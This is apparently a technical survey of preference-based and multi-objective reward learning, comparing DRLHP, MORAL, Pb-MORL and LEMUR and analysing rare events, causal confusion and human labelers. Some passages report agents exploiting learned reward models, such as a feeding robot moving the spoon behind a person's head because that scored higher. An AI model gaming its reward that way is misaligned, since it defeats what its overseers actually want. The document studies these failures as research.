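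The reward for each step at the fire also has to be small, less than a fortieth of the reward for a rescue, so that one more rescue outweighs 40 more steps at the fire. Even without any forgetting, an error of that size in the predicted reward for a single step could cancel the incentive to fight the fire.

Peschl urges care with the comparison in the thesis, because MORAL had the fire reward and the demonstrations. He argues that this partly explains why DRLHP learned more slowly, but not necessarily why its final result was poor. It could also explain the poor result if the labels never made the value of the fire clear, because twelve million training steps improve the agent's score on the learned reward but add no information about what the labeler wants.

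A reward model can lose what it learned earlier when it is trained on new comparisons. *FLoRA* (2025) trained one on closing a drawer, then fine-tuned it on a small number of comparisons about style. Afterwards the model gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations, and an agent trained with it avoided the left side of the drawer. But those comparisons introduced a different criterion after the original training, whereas in Emergency one labeler used the same rule throughout.

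Researchers could test for forgetting directly by saving some early tied pairs and checking the reward model on them throughout training. If the model ranked them correctly at first and wrongly later, it forgot. If it never ranked them correctly, the labels or the network were inadequate from the start. Giving DRLHP the fire reward would also show how much of MORAL's lead came from having that reward. Without such tests, forgetting is one plausible explanation among several.

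### The Delivery grid

The second task, Delivery, has more objectives. On a 16-by-16 grid, the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean up pollution while avoiding vases. There are 12 opportunities for each of the three jobs, too many to complete in that time. The program has a hand-written reward for deliveries and learns the rewards for helping and cleaning from separate experts, each of whom gave 1,000 demonstrations in the thesis.

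Peschl and colleagues tested three target ratios of deliveries, people helped and cells cleaned: 3:1:1, 1:3:1 and 1:1:3. The scripted teacher for MORAL converts each trajectory's results into proportions and prefers the trajectory whose proportions are closer to the target. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

This teacher ignores how much the agent gets done. With a target of 3 to 1 to 1, it prefers a run with 3 deliveries, 1 person helped and 1 cell cleaned to a run with 6, 4 and 4. The second run is better on all three objectives, but its divergence from the target is about 0.06, while the first run matches the target proportions exactly. At worst, such answers could teach DRLHP that doing less is better. MORAL is protected from this because its weights cannot be negative, a restriction DRLHP lacks.

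In practice, DRLHP received different feedback than MORAL did, and much more of it. DRLHP received 5,000 comparisons, while MORAL was limited to 25 in the thesis. Peschl explains that MORAL's demonstrations already covered the vases, while DRLHP had to learn about them from its labels. To produce those labels, Peschl first trained MORAL and used its recorded results as a starting point. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two methods learned from different sources of feedback, one of which depended on MORAL's results.

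Peschl concludes that combining demonstrations with comparisons is more efficient than using one kind of feedback. On their own, the results for MORAL support the narrower claim that a few comparisons can set the balance between rewards that are already available. For example, with a target ratio of 1:2:3 for helping, delivering and cleaning, the agent helped about 3 people, delivered 5 packages and cleaned 7 cells.

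### Comparisons that state the weights

Pb-MORL, the method in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), learns the whole reward vector from comparisons, without demonstrations. It attaches a set of weights to every question. The labeler says which clip would be better if, for example, cleaning counted for 0.8 and care for 0.2, rather than which is better overall.

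The reward model outputs one reward per objective. For each question, the program computes each clip's discounted return on every objective, takes the weighted sum of these returns, and puts the difference between the two clips' sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the predicted returns for cleaning and care are 3 and 1 for clip A, and 1 and 2 for clip B. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sums are 2.6 and 1.2, and the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A is 80%. With the weights reversed, the sums are 1.4 and 1.8, and the probability is 40%. Asking about the same pair under several weights therefore provides information about the separate rewards.

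The owner can therefore change the weights after training without new labels, which a single score does not allow. Mu and colleagues train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so changing them does not require retraining either.

They prove four theorems, assuming a teacher who can compare any two clips under any weights and never contradicts itself:

- As clips become infinitely long, a policy that the teacher ranks first under some set of weights is Pareto-optimal.
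- Trying all the weights finds every policy on a convex Pareto front, meaning one without the kind of inward dent that weighted sums miss.
- Questions about one objective at a time can find every Pareto-optimal policy on a front of any shape.
- If the learned reward agrees with the teacher on clips of every length, maximizing it gives the teacher's favorite policy for the chosen weights.

The first theorem also needs all the weights to be positive. If cleaning has a weight of 1 and care has a weight of 0, a policy with returns of 9 and 2 ties with one that returns 9 and 5, although the second is better. The third theorem works because the teacher's answers show directly whether one policy beats another on every objective. The algorithm that Mu and colleagues tested instead maximizes weighted sums, so it can miss balanced policies.

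Finite clips suffice if the clips in every pair differ enough in value. With a discount factor of 0.99, weighted rewards between −1 and 1, and a difference of at least 1 between clips, the formula requires clips of 528 steps. The experiments used clips of 3 to 10 steps. In one task six steps made up a complete run, but in the others the theorem provides little information about clips this short.

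### How well Pb-MORL did

Mu and colleagues compared Pb-MORL with the same kind of learning algorithm trained on the true reward vector. Their measures included expected utility, which is the average weighted return over randomly chosen weights, and hypervolume, which is how much of the space of possible returns the policies cover. For the vacuum cleaner, Hurried covers a 9 by 2 rectangle and Careful covers a 6 by 7 rectangle. These overlap in a 6 by 2 area, so together they cover 18 + 42 − 12 = 48. Erratic, at 5 by 3, lies inside Careful's rectangle and adds nothing.

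| Task | Objectives | Expected utility against true rewards | Hypervolume against true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine looking for treasure | Treasure, time | Similar | No clear verdict in the text |
| Choosing fruit | Six nutrients | Equal | Higher |
| Gathering gold and gems | Gold, gems, survival | Close | Lower |
| Energy storage | Electricity cost, battery wear | Higher | Equal |
| Highway driving | Speed, lane position, collisions | Higher | Higher |

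The scripted teacher's answers came from the true rewards, so they contain no extra information about the goals. When Pb-MORL does better than an agent trained on those rewards, the advantage must come from the training process. On the highway, the agent trained on the true rewards improved, got much worse and then recovered slowly, while Pb-MORL stayed stable. Mu and colleagues suggest that the true rewards made the agent concentrate on speed until collisions forced it to change.

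These experiments made comparisons only with the true rewards, so they don't show whether a single reward model would have done worse. Each round of feedback required 3,000 answers, because 300 pairs were each judged under 10 sets of weights. At the 750 pairs an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, a person would need four hours per round. If there was a round every 500 steps of the million-step training run, as the listed settings suggest, the full run would take six million answers.

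A program that can read the separate returns can easily follow the weights exactly. A person would have to watch two driving clips and decide which is better if speed counts for 0.37, lane position for 0.21 and safety for 0.42. Someone who could do this reliably could probably also judge each objective separately, which would be simpler.

Mu and colleagues also propose treating disagreement between labelers as a difference in weights, so that an aggressive driver and a cautious one become two settings of the same policy. This works if the program has each driver's weights, but ordinary preference data contain only the labelers' answers.

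### One reward model per teacher

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward model for each teacher. As in *PEBBLE*, the agent explores before any labeling, and the program updates stored rewards as the reward models change. The teachers compare 50-step clips. Six policies train on the resulting reward vector, which has one entry per teacher. Each policy weights the teachers differently, and all six learn from a shared store of experience.

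Each teacher in these tests is a labeler with several goals. In the simulated running task, one scripted teacher gives speed a weight of 0.6 and low effort a weight of 0.4, and the other reverses these weights. The teachers for a hopping robot have different priorities for speed, height and energy. For a robot arm that closes a drawer, one teacher puts more weight on progress and the other puts more on gentle movement.

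The fourth task is landing a spacecraft. Both teachers give a weight of 0.6 to progress toward the landing pad and 0.05 to the final landing. They differ only in whether to save fuel in the main engine or the side engines. These weights don't match Adikari and colleagues' description of the task as a conflict between stable landings and saving fuel.

In the main version, the program varies the weights slightly from question to question and gives them to the reward model, as in Pb-MORL. A teacher whose usual weight on speed is 0.6 answers each question using a weight that typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.09.

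### Why the pooled and averaged baselines stayed flat

Two of the comparison methods combine the teachers' feedback into one reward. The pooled baseline trains one reward model on all the teachers' labels. The averaged baseline trains separate reward models and then trains a single agent on the mean of their rewards. Both had the same number of labels as LEMUR but made almost no progress on any of the four tasks. Adikari and colleagues take this as evidence that combining conflicting feedback into one number harms performance.

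This explanation is doubtful for the averaged baseline, because averaging alone can hardly explain why it failed to learn to run when LEMUR's agents succeeded. The mean of the two running teachers' true rewards weights speed and low effort at 0.5 each, close to each teacher's own weighting. LEMUR's policies also maximize weighted sums of the learned rewards. If their six starting weights were evenly spaced, two would be 0.4 and 0.6, close to the baseline's equal weights.

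The shared experience is a more likely cause, since an agent training alone doesn't benefit from what five others have tried. When Adikari and colleagues removed the shared experience from LEMUR on the running task, performance fell more than when they removed any other part they tested.

The scoring also favors methods with several policies. Each teacher's reported return is the best among recent episodes from any of the six policies, while a single-policy method has only one policy's episodes to choose from. The two teachers' scores may come from different policies, so high scores for both do not show that any one policy balanced their wishes.

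Even if pooling were to blame, the test would concern disagreement between teachers. It is not evidence that DRLHP fails with one labeler who weighs several goals consistently.

In another experiment, on the running task, Adikari and colleagues replaced each teacher's model with three ordinary networks, as in DRLHP. Each network output a single number and was not given the weights. The agent still improved steadily for both teachers, though the version with known weights did somewhat better and varied less. So an ordinary reward model can learn a useful mixture of two goals from one teacher, at least in a task where speed and effort vary all the time.

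### LEMUR against Pb-MORL and MORAL

The comparison with Pb-MORL is fairer because both methods had six policies. The version of Pb-MORL in this test trains one model on both teachers' labels, and its hypervolume was level with LEMUR's on three of the four tasks:

| Task | LEMUR | Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 11,000 ± 350 | 10,900 ± 570 |
| Hopping | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million |
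| Running | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million |
| Closing a drawer | 2.4 ± 1.0 million | 3.0 ± 2.3 million |

Adikari and colleagues explain Pb-MORL's weaker returns by saying that it has to average over conflicting labels. But opposite answers about the same pair need not conflict if the model is given the weights behind each answer, because a reward vector can make the fast clip better under one set of weights and the gentle clip better under another. On the running task, the pooled model's rewards matched the true ones about as well as LEMUR's did, with rank correlations of 0.70 for the pooled model and 0.71 for LEMUR. On hopping, the correlations were 0.51 for the pooled model and 0.95 for LEMUR. Separate models can therefore help a lot, but the cause is not clear.

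Hypervolume doesn't fully measure the quality of a compromise either. On the running task, Adikari and colleagues also scored the best single policy in each group, giving the less satisfied teacher twice the weight of the other. LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886 and Pb-MORL's 3,313, though their hypervolumes were nearly the same.

Adikari and colleagues also tested MORAL, using demonstrations from agents trained on the true rewards. On the hopping task, its returns peaked midway through training and then fell. They attribute the fall to MORAL's fixed rewards, which aren't corrected when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations. Ibarz and colleagues saw agents exploit frozen reward models in the same way. MORAL's success on two small grids may therefore not carry over to harder tasks.

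On the running task, LEMUR used 3,900 comparisons per teacher by default, which would take a person about five hours to label at the rate that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Adikari and colleagues tried between 260 and 5,200. More comparisons led to faster learning and better results, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. Performance was still reasonable with 15% of the labels reversed. When the teachers disagreed more, with one giving speed a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, LEMUR still achieved over 90% of the return of an agent trained on the true rewards. All the teachers were programs, except in a small trial with people.

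### What each method has to know in advance

These methods need fewer comparisons partly because they get other information first, so their label counts alone are misleading.

| Method | Information besides the choices | Question to the labeler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRLHP | None about the objectives | Which clip is better? | One policy |
| MORAL | Demonstrations for each learned reward, and any rewards written by hand | Which trajectory is better? | One policy |
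| Pb-MORL | The number of objectives and the weights for each question | Which clip is better under these weights? | A policy that accepts any weights |
| LEMUR, main version | Who gave each answer, the number of reward components and the weights for each question | Which clip is better under weights close to your own? | Six policies |
| LEMUR, ordinary reward models | Who gave each answer | Which clip is better? | Six policies |
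| Drago and colleagues' model | The number of objectives and a list of features | Which is better, or are they equal or incomparable? | A reward vector |

Drago and colleagues argue that stating the weights, or asking about each objective separately, in effect turns the problem back into a single-objective one. This is true of each individual question, because the labeler no longer has to resolve the conflict between objectives, which also makes the answers easier to learn from. Whoever chooses the weights or the final policy has to resolve it instead.

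MORAL leaves the weights open but, unlike DRLHP, still needs the criteria in advance. If a DRLHP labeler dislikes something the designer did not anticipate, such as a robot startling the cat, the labels can reflect it from the first clip in which it happens. In MORAL, once the first stage is over, comparisons can change how much each reward counts but cannot add a new one. Peschl also notes that real demonstrations may not separate neatly into objectives. A careful driver, for example, usually demonstrates speed, comfort and safety at once.

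## Simulated tests: when an objective is rarely seen

On the Delivery grid, the agent also had to avoid eight vases, which break when it steps on them. Peschl and colleagues report that DRLHP did not learn this objective for two of the three target ratios, 1:3:1 and 1:1:3. They suspect an exploration problem, in which trajectories with few broken vases seldom appeared in the comparisons and the reward model therefore improved its predictions more by learning the other objectives. They did not test this explanation separately.

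Careful trajectories may not have been so rare. By a rough calculation, an agent that entered a new random cell at each of its 50 steps would break 1.6 vases on average, and none in 17% of runs. Real agents revisit cells and spend steps on their jobs, so they would probably break fewer. Many early pairs should therefore have differed in the number of broken vases.

The other objectives probably decided the labels. DRLHP's scripted teacher preferred the trajectory whose results had the smaller squared error from MORAL's average results. Suppose the target is 2 packages, 6 people helped, 2 cells cleaned and no broken vases. A trajectory that matches the target except for helping 5 people and breaking 2 vases has a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. One that matches it except for helping 3 people has an error of 9, so the teacher prefers the trajectory with the broken vases.

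This teacher may also explain why Peschl and colleagues report no such failure for the ratio 3:1:1. MORAL broke more vases when deliveries had more weight, because the hand-written delivery reward does not account for vases. The target for that ratio therefore probably included more broken vases, so DRLHP had less to learn.

### How few comparisons show a rare event

Suppose a robot vacuum topples a vase in a share p of all clips. Two random clips differ on this if exactly one of them shows the accident, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.02, about 39 of 1,000 pairs differ. With p = 0.001, about 2 do, and there is a 14% chance that none of the 1,000 does.

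A more common objective decides many of these labels. Suppose the amount of dirt collected is unrelated to the accidents. In half of the pairs where only one clip shows an accident, that clip also shows less cleaning, so the labeler would have preferred the other clip anyway. Suppose that in another 20%, the clip with the accident shows so much more cleaning that the labeler prefers it despite the accident. The accident then changes the label only in the remaining 30%, where the clip with the accident shows more cleaning, but not enough to make up for the broken vase.

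| Share of clips with the accident | Pairs per 1,000 that differ on it | Answers that the accident changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 54 |
| 2% | 39 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 98% | 39 | 12 |

With accidents in 2% of clips, a reward model based only on dirt would predict 98.8% of the answers correctly. DRLHP assumes that 10% of answers are random, so it can easily treat the 12 answers that this model gets wrong as mistakes in the answers themselves.

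The last row shows that a rare avoidance is as hard to see as a rare accident, but the two cases develop differently during training. If accidents are rare and the reward model doesn't account for them, the agent may start to cause more of them to clean faster. The accidents then appear in more clips, and new answers can correct the model. When 20% of clips contain an accident, for instance, the two clips differ in 320 of 1,000 pairs. If nearly every clip contains a broken vase, however, further training doesn't produce more pairs that differ unless the agent happens to try something more careful.

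An accident that stays rare doesn't get this correction either, but it may still matter a great deal. With clips of 1.7 seconds, an event that appears in one clip out of 1,000 happens about every 28 minutes.

Training spreads credit equally across a clip's steps, so the few useful answers don't isolate the step where a vase falls. If clips have 25 steps, the 12 answers that the accident changed lower the predicted reward of 300 steps, of which perhaps 12 show a vase falling. Other clips have to restore the reward for the remaining 288. If the robot seldom appears near the vases in other clips, the model may learn to penalize that corner of the room instead of the accident.

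Choosing pairs by disagreement between networks may not help, because both DRLHP and the version that Lee and colleagues tested can choose only among randomly drawn pairs. With ten candidate pairs per question, 1,000 questions come from 10,000 pairs. If p = 0.001, only about 20 of these pairs differ on the accident, so even a perfect choice could find no more than that.

The three networks may also make nearly the same predictions about those 20. If none of them was trained on an example of a falling vase, all three may base their predictions on the dirt, so the program asks about something else. The method can work because networks often give different outputs for unfamiliar input, but this is less likely for a small object that all of them have learned to ignore.

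### Late rewards and ties

A reward that comes only at the end of a run can look just as rare, even if every run succeeds, because most clips leave out the ending. If a program cuts each 1,000-step run into 40 clips of 25 steps, only one clip per run shows the ending. In about 49 of 1,000 random pairs, exactly one clip shows it. The designer can fix this by taking more clips from the end or by showing whole runs.

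Nobody knows in advance which clips will show a rare accident. Making clips ten times as long would raise the share that show it from 0.1% to about 1%, but the labeler would have to watch ten times as much footage, and the credit from each answer would be spread over ten times as many steps. Choosing different clips also doesn't help with a late reward if the agent never reaches it, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations.

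With only one objective, two clips without the event end in a tie. Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that ties were fairly common in Atari games with sparse rewards, where often neither clip earned any points. Ties never made up a large majority of the data, because a clip covers more than a single moment. The researchers add that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common.

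A tie pulls the predicted total rewards of the two clips together, which removes false differences in reward between uneventful steps. If the labeler then prefers a clip in which something happens, the event is the main remaining difference that could explain the preference. But if every pair is a tie, a reward model that gives all steps the same reward fits perfectly, and the data don't show whether the event is good or bad.

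With several objectives, this benefit largely disappears. Two clips without an accident usually differ in the amount of dirt collected, so the labeler picks the one with the cleaner floor instead of declaring a tie, and that choice contains no information about vases.

### Accurate predictions, bad behavior

Gaps in the clips also cause trouble when there is a single hidden reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted reward models to 52,326 scripted comparisons on each of three tasks. In these simulations, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The reward models predicted the answers for new pairs well, but agents trained on them did badly:

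| Task | Correct predictions | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The large number of comparisons comes from pairing only 324 trajectories in every possible way. A well-trained agent produced these trajectories with varying amounts of random action mixed in. More labels for the same trajectories would not have shown any new behavior.

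In the feeding task, nearly all of these trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further in that direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while a policy that fed the person properly scored 124. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the model relies on something that accompanied the real cause of the preference.

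Checking predictions on new pairs did not expose the error, because those pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs. Larger networks did not reliably help. But on a simulated running robot, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when there were at least 7,140 comparisons.

Tien and colleagues also tried adding new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's predictions stayed accurate, but the policy still behaved poorly. Continued labeling had corrected such exploits in the Atari games, but new clips are evidently not enough on every task, though Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary.

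McKinney and colleagues found the same weakness in states that a well-behaved agent rarely visits. In their two-room world, a single network sometimes gave states in the outer room a higher reward than any state in the inner room, where the agent should stay. The agent that trained alongside the reward model did about equally well with one network or five, so its behavior did not reveal the problem. Averaging the networks lowered these mistakenly high rewards, but it cannot add a penalty for an accident that no comparison has covered.

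### Getting the event into the clips

If the agent rarely produces the relevant behavior, the obvious remedy is better exploration. *PEBBLE* has the agent explore before labeling starts, and Nabail and colleagues have it seek out uncertain behavior during training. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a reward bonus for steps on which several reward models' predictions differ, and tests this on robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher.

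Methods that rely on disagreement between networks will not direct the agent to investigate vases if all the networks ignore them, as described above. Random exploration breaks vases but rarely produces a run that carefully avoids them. In Delivery, Peschl and colleagues had already given DRLHP a bonus for varied actions four times as large as MORAL's. They suggest using a separate exploration policy to generate comparisons in sparse environments, but on a real robot that policy would have to cause accidents in order to explore them.

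*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by synthesizing the clips. A program first learns from random trajectories how the environment responds to actions. It then generates hypothetical behavior to meet one of four aims: make the reward models disagree, get a high predicted reward, get a low one, or differ from everything already labeled. Behavior with a high predicted reward can reveal ways to exploit the reward models, while behavior with a low one adds unsafe examples that an agent trying to do well would seldom produce.

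A simulated user marked each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In a navigation task, the reward model learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and the final agent never entered one. The comparison methods did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The result depends on how well the program models the environment. If its training data doesn't include a vase falling, it may generate a clip of the robot driving straight through a vase. Reddy and colleagues therefore favor realistic clips, but too strong a preference for realism rules out the unusual situations that the method is meant to find. They write that labelers could, in principle, compare the made-up clips instead of marking each step.

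### Demonstrations and hand-written rewards

Demonstrations can supply the missing contrast. In Delivery, the two experts avoided vases while helping people or cleaning. Each vase the agent broke therefore helped MORAL's reward network distinguish the agent's steps from an expert's, without any comparisons about vases.

Peschl and colleagues then tested whether a hostile labeler could undo this. They removed the delivery reward and kept only the two rewards learned from demonstrations. The labeler, a program, answered 25 comparisons and always chose the run that broke more vases. On average over three training runs, the agent still broke fewer and fewer vases as it trained.

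MORAL's weights cannot be negative, which explains the result. If one learned reward gives −2 for a broken vase and the other gives −3, equal weights of 0.5 give −2.5, and no permitted weights turn the penalty into a bonus. The labeler can at most shift weight toward the milder penalty. Peschl and colleagues point out that this protection holds only if every reward in the vector leads to safe behavior. The delivery reward does not meet this condition, because breaking a vase does not change it. The restriction would also prevent a well-meaning labeler from correcting a bad habit that all the experts shared.

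A designer who can detect the rare event automatically could instead write a penalty for it by hand. Peschl and colleagues warn that a fixed reward is hard to combine with DRLHP's, which changes throughout training. Suppose toppling a vase loses 5 points and collecting a gram of dirt earns 1. If the program later rescales the learned reward so that a gram earns 0.1, the same penalty cancels out the reward for 50 grams instead of 5. The designer would also be setting the trade-off by hand again.

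One can instead give the reward model an input that indicates when the event has happened, and let the comparisons determine the event's value. Tien and colleagues tried this on the scratching task, where a scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs already included all the measurements needed to identify a successful scratch, but neither more comparisons nor a larger network led to successful scratching. Adding one input that indicated a successful scratch improved performance drastically. Such an input makes an event easier to recognize, but the comparisons can't determine the event's value if it never appears in the clips.

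### Labeling events directly

A labeler can also state what happens in a clip instead of comparing it with another. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) use such labels to teach an agent many kinds of behavior at once, such as running and backflips. They prove that as the number of kinds grows, the chance that a comparison about one chosen kind is informative falls roughly in inverse proportion. The chance that a direct label identifies some relevant kind stays the same.

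For example, suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over the relevant kinds. By their formula, the chance that a comparison is informative is 19% with two relevant kinds and 3% with 16. For a direct label, it is 50% in both cases. In a simulated navigation task with 2 to 16 target areas, agents trained on direct labels covered the areas fairly evenly, while agents trained on comparisons covered them much less well when there were four or more.

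The proof assigns each comparison to one kind of behavior in advance, which DRLHP does not do. An ordinary comparison shows two clips, so it is about twice as likely as a single label to include a rare accident. But a direct label records the accident regardless of how the clip does on other objectives. If 2% of clips contain an accident, 1,000 direct labels will mark about 20 accidents. In the earlier example, the accident changed only 12 answers in 1,000 comparisons, which required watching 2,000 clips.

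When Hussonnois and colleagues picked clips at random, only 15% of the labels for a four-legged robot and 2% of those for a hopping robot concerned a relevant behavior. They raised the share above 50% by grouping clips by the kind of behavior they were predicted to show and drawing equally from each group. This works only for kinds of behavior the program has already learned to recognize.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) offers a way to find situations that the program doesn't yet recognize. The method keeps a count of the states that labelers have already seen and selects a trajectory for labeling if enough of its states are new. It doesn't rely on disagreement between networks. The evaluator marks a clip as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and the reward for the agent's main task is already known.

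Each step inherits its clip's label, and the program treats a step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe clips than in safe ones. If the labels are correct and cover every state, a harmless step that often precedes accidents may still count as unsafe, but an unsafe step can't count as safe because it never appears in a safe clip. Shorter clips reduce these false alarms but require more labels. Chirra and colleagues recommend them when violations are sparse. Their agents did nearly as well as agents given the true safety costs.

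*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) found the method of Chirra and colleagues too cautious on harder tasks. In one task, a robot must reach goals without collisions while keeping its average safety cost at or below 20. The method kept the cost at 8.2, but its return was only 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent that knew the true costs.

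Li and colleagues also point out that a model can underestimate average cost even when labelers compare runs and mark each one as safe or unsafe. Whether the average stays within a limit depends on how bad the rare accidents are. Suppose 95 of 100 runs cost 10 and five cost 300, because one collision leads to others. The average is 24.5, above the limit of 20. A model that predicts a cost of 40 for the five bad runs ranks every run correctly and puts each on the right side of the limit, but its predicted average is only 11.5.

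With the standard Bradley-Terry model, agents exceeded the true limit on five of six robot tasks. On the task with a limit of 20, the average cost was 27.0. Li and colleagues therefore train the model to place unsafe runs above the limit by a margin. This reduced the cost on that task to 18.5 and the return only from 24.3 to 23.4, but too large a margin made the agent overly cautious. The labels don't show how bad an accident was, so the margin has to substitute for that information.

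The method also assumes that labelers make no mistakes, an assumption that matters more when accidents are rare. If 20 of 1,000 clips contain an accident and the labeler wrongly marks 1% of the other 980 as unsafe, about a third of the "unsafe" labels are false.

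## Studies with human labelers

Scripted teachers make only the mistakes that a researcher programs into them, while people make others and may judge a clip by something other than the rewards in it. To see how much this matters, Christiano and colleagues ran DRLHP on the same robot tasks and Atari games with human labelers. Most of the labelers were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They received a short description of each task and, for Atari, instructions to play the game for five minutes first.

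### What the answers cost and how well they worked

The labelers answered 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, taking three to five seconds each on average. Christiano and colleagues report that each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The upper figure is consistent only with quick answers, since 5,500 comparisons take 4.6 hours at three seconds each and 7.6 hours at five.

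"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that a day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25. At five seconds per label, the labor would cost about $50. Because labor and computing costs were so close, the paper argues that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. This argument is less convincing for tasks that need expert labelers.

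| Task | Labelers | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Contractors | 700 | Better than the scripted teacher |
| Seven other robot tasks | Contractors, but an author for Reacher and Cheetah | 700 | Between half as efficient as the scripted teacher and equally efficient |
| Enduro | Contractors | 5,500 | Better than training on the true reward |
| Q*bert | Contractors | 5,500 | Never got past the first level |
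| Five other Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 | Mostly similar to the scripted teacher or slightly worse |

On the Atari games, 5,500 human answers often worked only about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and uneven working hours made the human answers less useful. When contractors label many clips in a short time, most of those clips come from the same stage of training and show similar situations. One contractor who didn't follow the usual schedule caused irregular progress on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

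Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, so small differences between people and the scripted teacher could be luck. The paper offers plausible explanations for the larger differences but does not test them separately.

Labelers on the Ant task had instructions to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright. Their feedback apparently guided the agent better than the standard reward's small bonus for staying upright. A scripted teacher following the same instruction might have done equally well, so the improvement may have come from the instruction rather than from the use of human labelers.

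In Enduro, where random driving rarely earns points, labelers tended to favor any progress toward passing another car, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. In Q*bert, the agent may have failed because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

### Instructions that rank the goals

Several of the robot tasks had two goals, and the instructions ranked them. On Hopper, labelers were told to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and to consider its height only if the clips were roughly tied. On Ant, standing upright came first and speed second. The labelers applied a trade-off the researchers had chosen, so these runs provide little evidence of how people weigh competing goals on their own.

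Even a labeler who follows such a rule perfectly can give answers that no single score fits. Suppose two Hopper clips count as roughly tied when their distances differ by at most 1:

| Clip | Distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 9 | 2 |
| R | 8 | 3 |

If a labeler prefers Q to P and R to Q because of height, but P to R because of distance, the preferences form a cycle. A reward model must then get at least one of the three comparisons wrong, and a researcher who looked only at the model's predictions might attribute the error to a careless labeler.

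### Behavior without a reward function

The method is most useful for tasks that have no reward function, and Christiano and colleagues tested it on three. The Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the sequence from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also collected in under an hour. An agent in the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

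The authors labeled all three tasks themselves. They knew what the algorithm needed, so an ordinary user might take longer. The tasks also had no hidden reward to measure the results against, so the main evidence was video of the trained agents.

### Judging a clip by its regret

DRLHP assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead respond to regret, which measures how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is

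regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

where R is the sum of rewards in the clip and V is the highest total reward an agent could still collect from a given state. A clip in which every action is the best available has a regret of zero. The probability of preferring A keeps its logistic form, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret_B − regret_A)))

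Suppose a robot vacuum loses one point per step until it reaches its charger, which is six steps away. In clip A it takes two steps toward the charger, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret of A is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and that of B is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, so the regret formula predicts that 98.2% of answers will favor A.

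The two formulas can also favor opposite clips. In another example from the paper, one clip ends as a car races toward a brick wall, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

One study tested the regret formula against the summed-reward formula on people's comparisons in a deterministic grid world. The regret formula predicted the comparisons better, and reward functions learned from them with it also tended to produce better policies.

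This finding leaves open whether people are judging the quality of the agent's decisions or the situation the agent is in when the clip ends. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that the two are equivalent when outcomes are certain but differ when luck is involved. In their example, a vehicle can enter a tunnel that leads to a random exit, and one of the exits ends the run with a loss of 50 points. If the vehicle enters and comes out close to its goal, the clip ends well although the decision was bad. The clip does poorly when judged by regret, but a labeler who cares about where the vehicle ends up would prefer it.

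The regret formula also assumes that labelers can recognize the best behavior. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic for labelers with less expertise. Someone who has played Pong for five minutes may be able to recognize the best play, but the same amount of practice is unlikely to be enough for a game that takes weeks to master.

DRLHP's contractors were told to judge only what happens in the clip. This instruction was closer to the summed-reward assumption, but they may not have followed it strictly. In Enduro, they favored progress toward passing a car, though the game gives no reward until the car has been passed.

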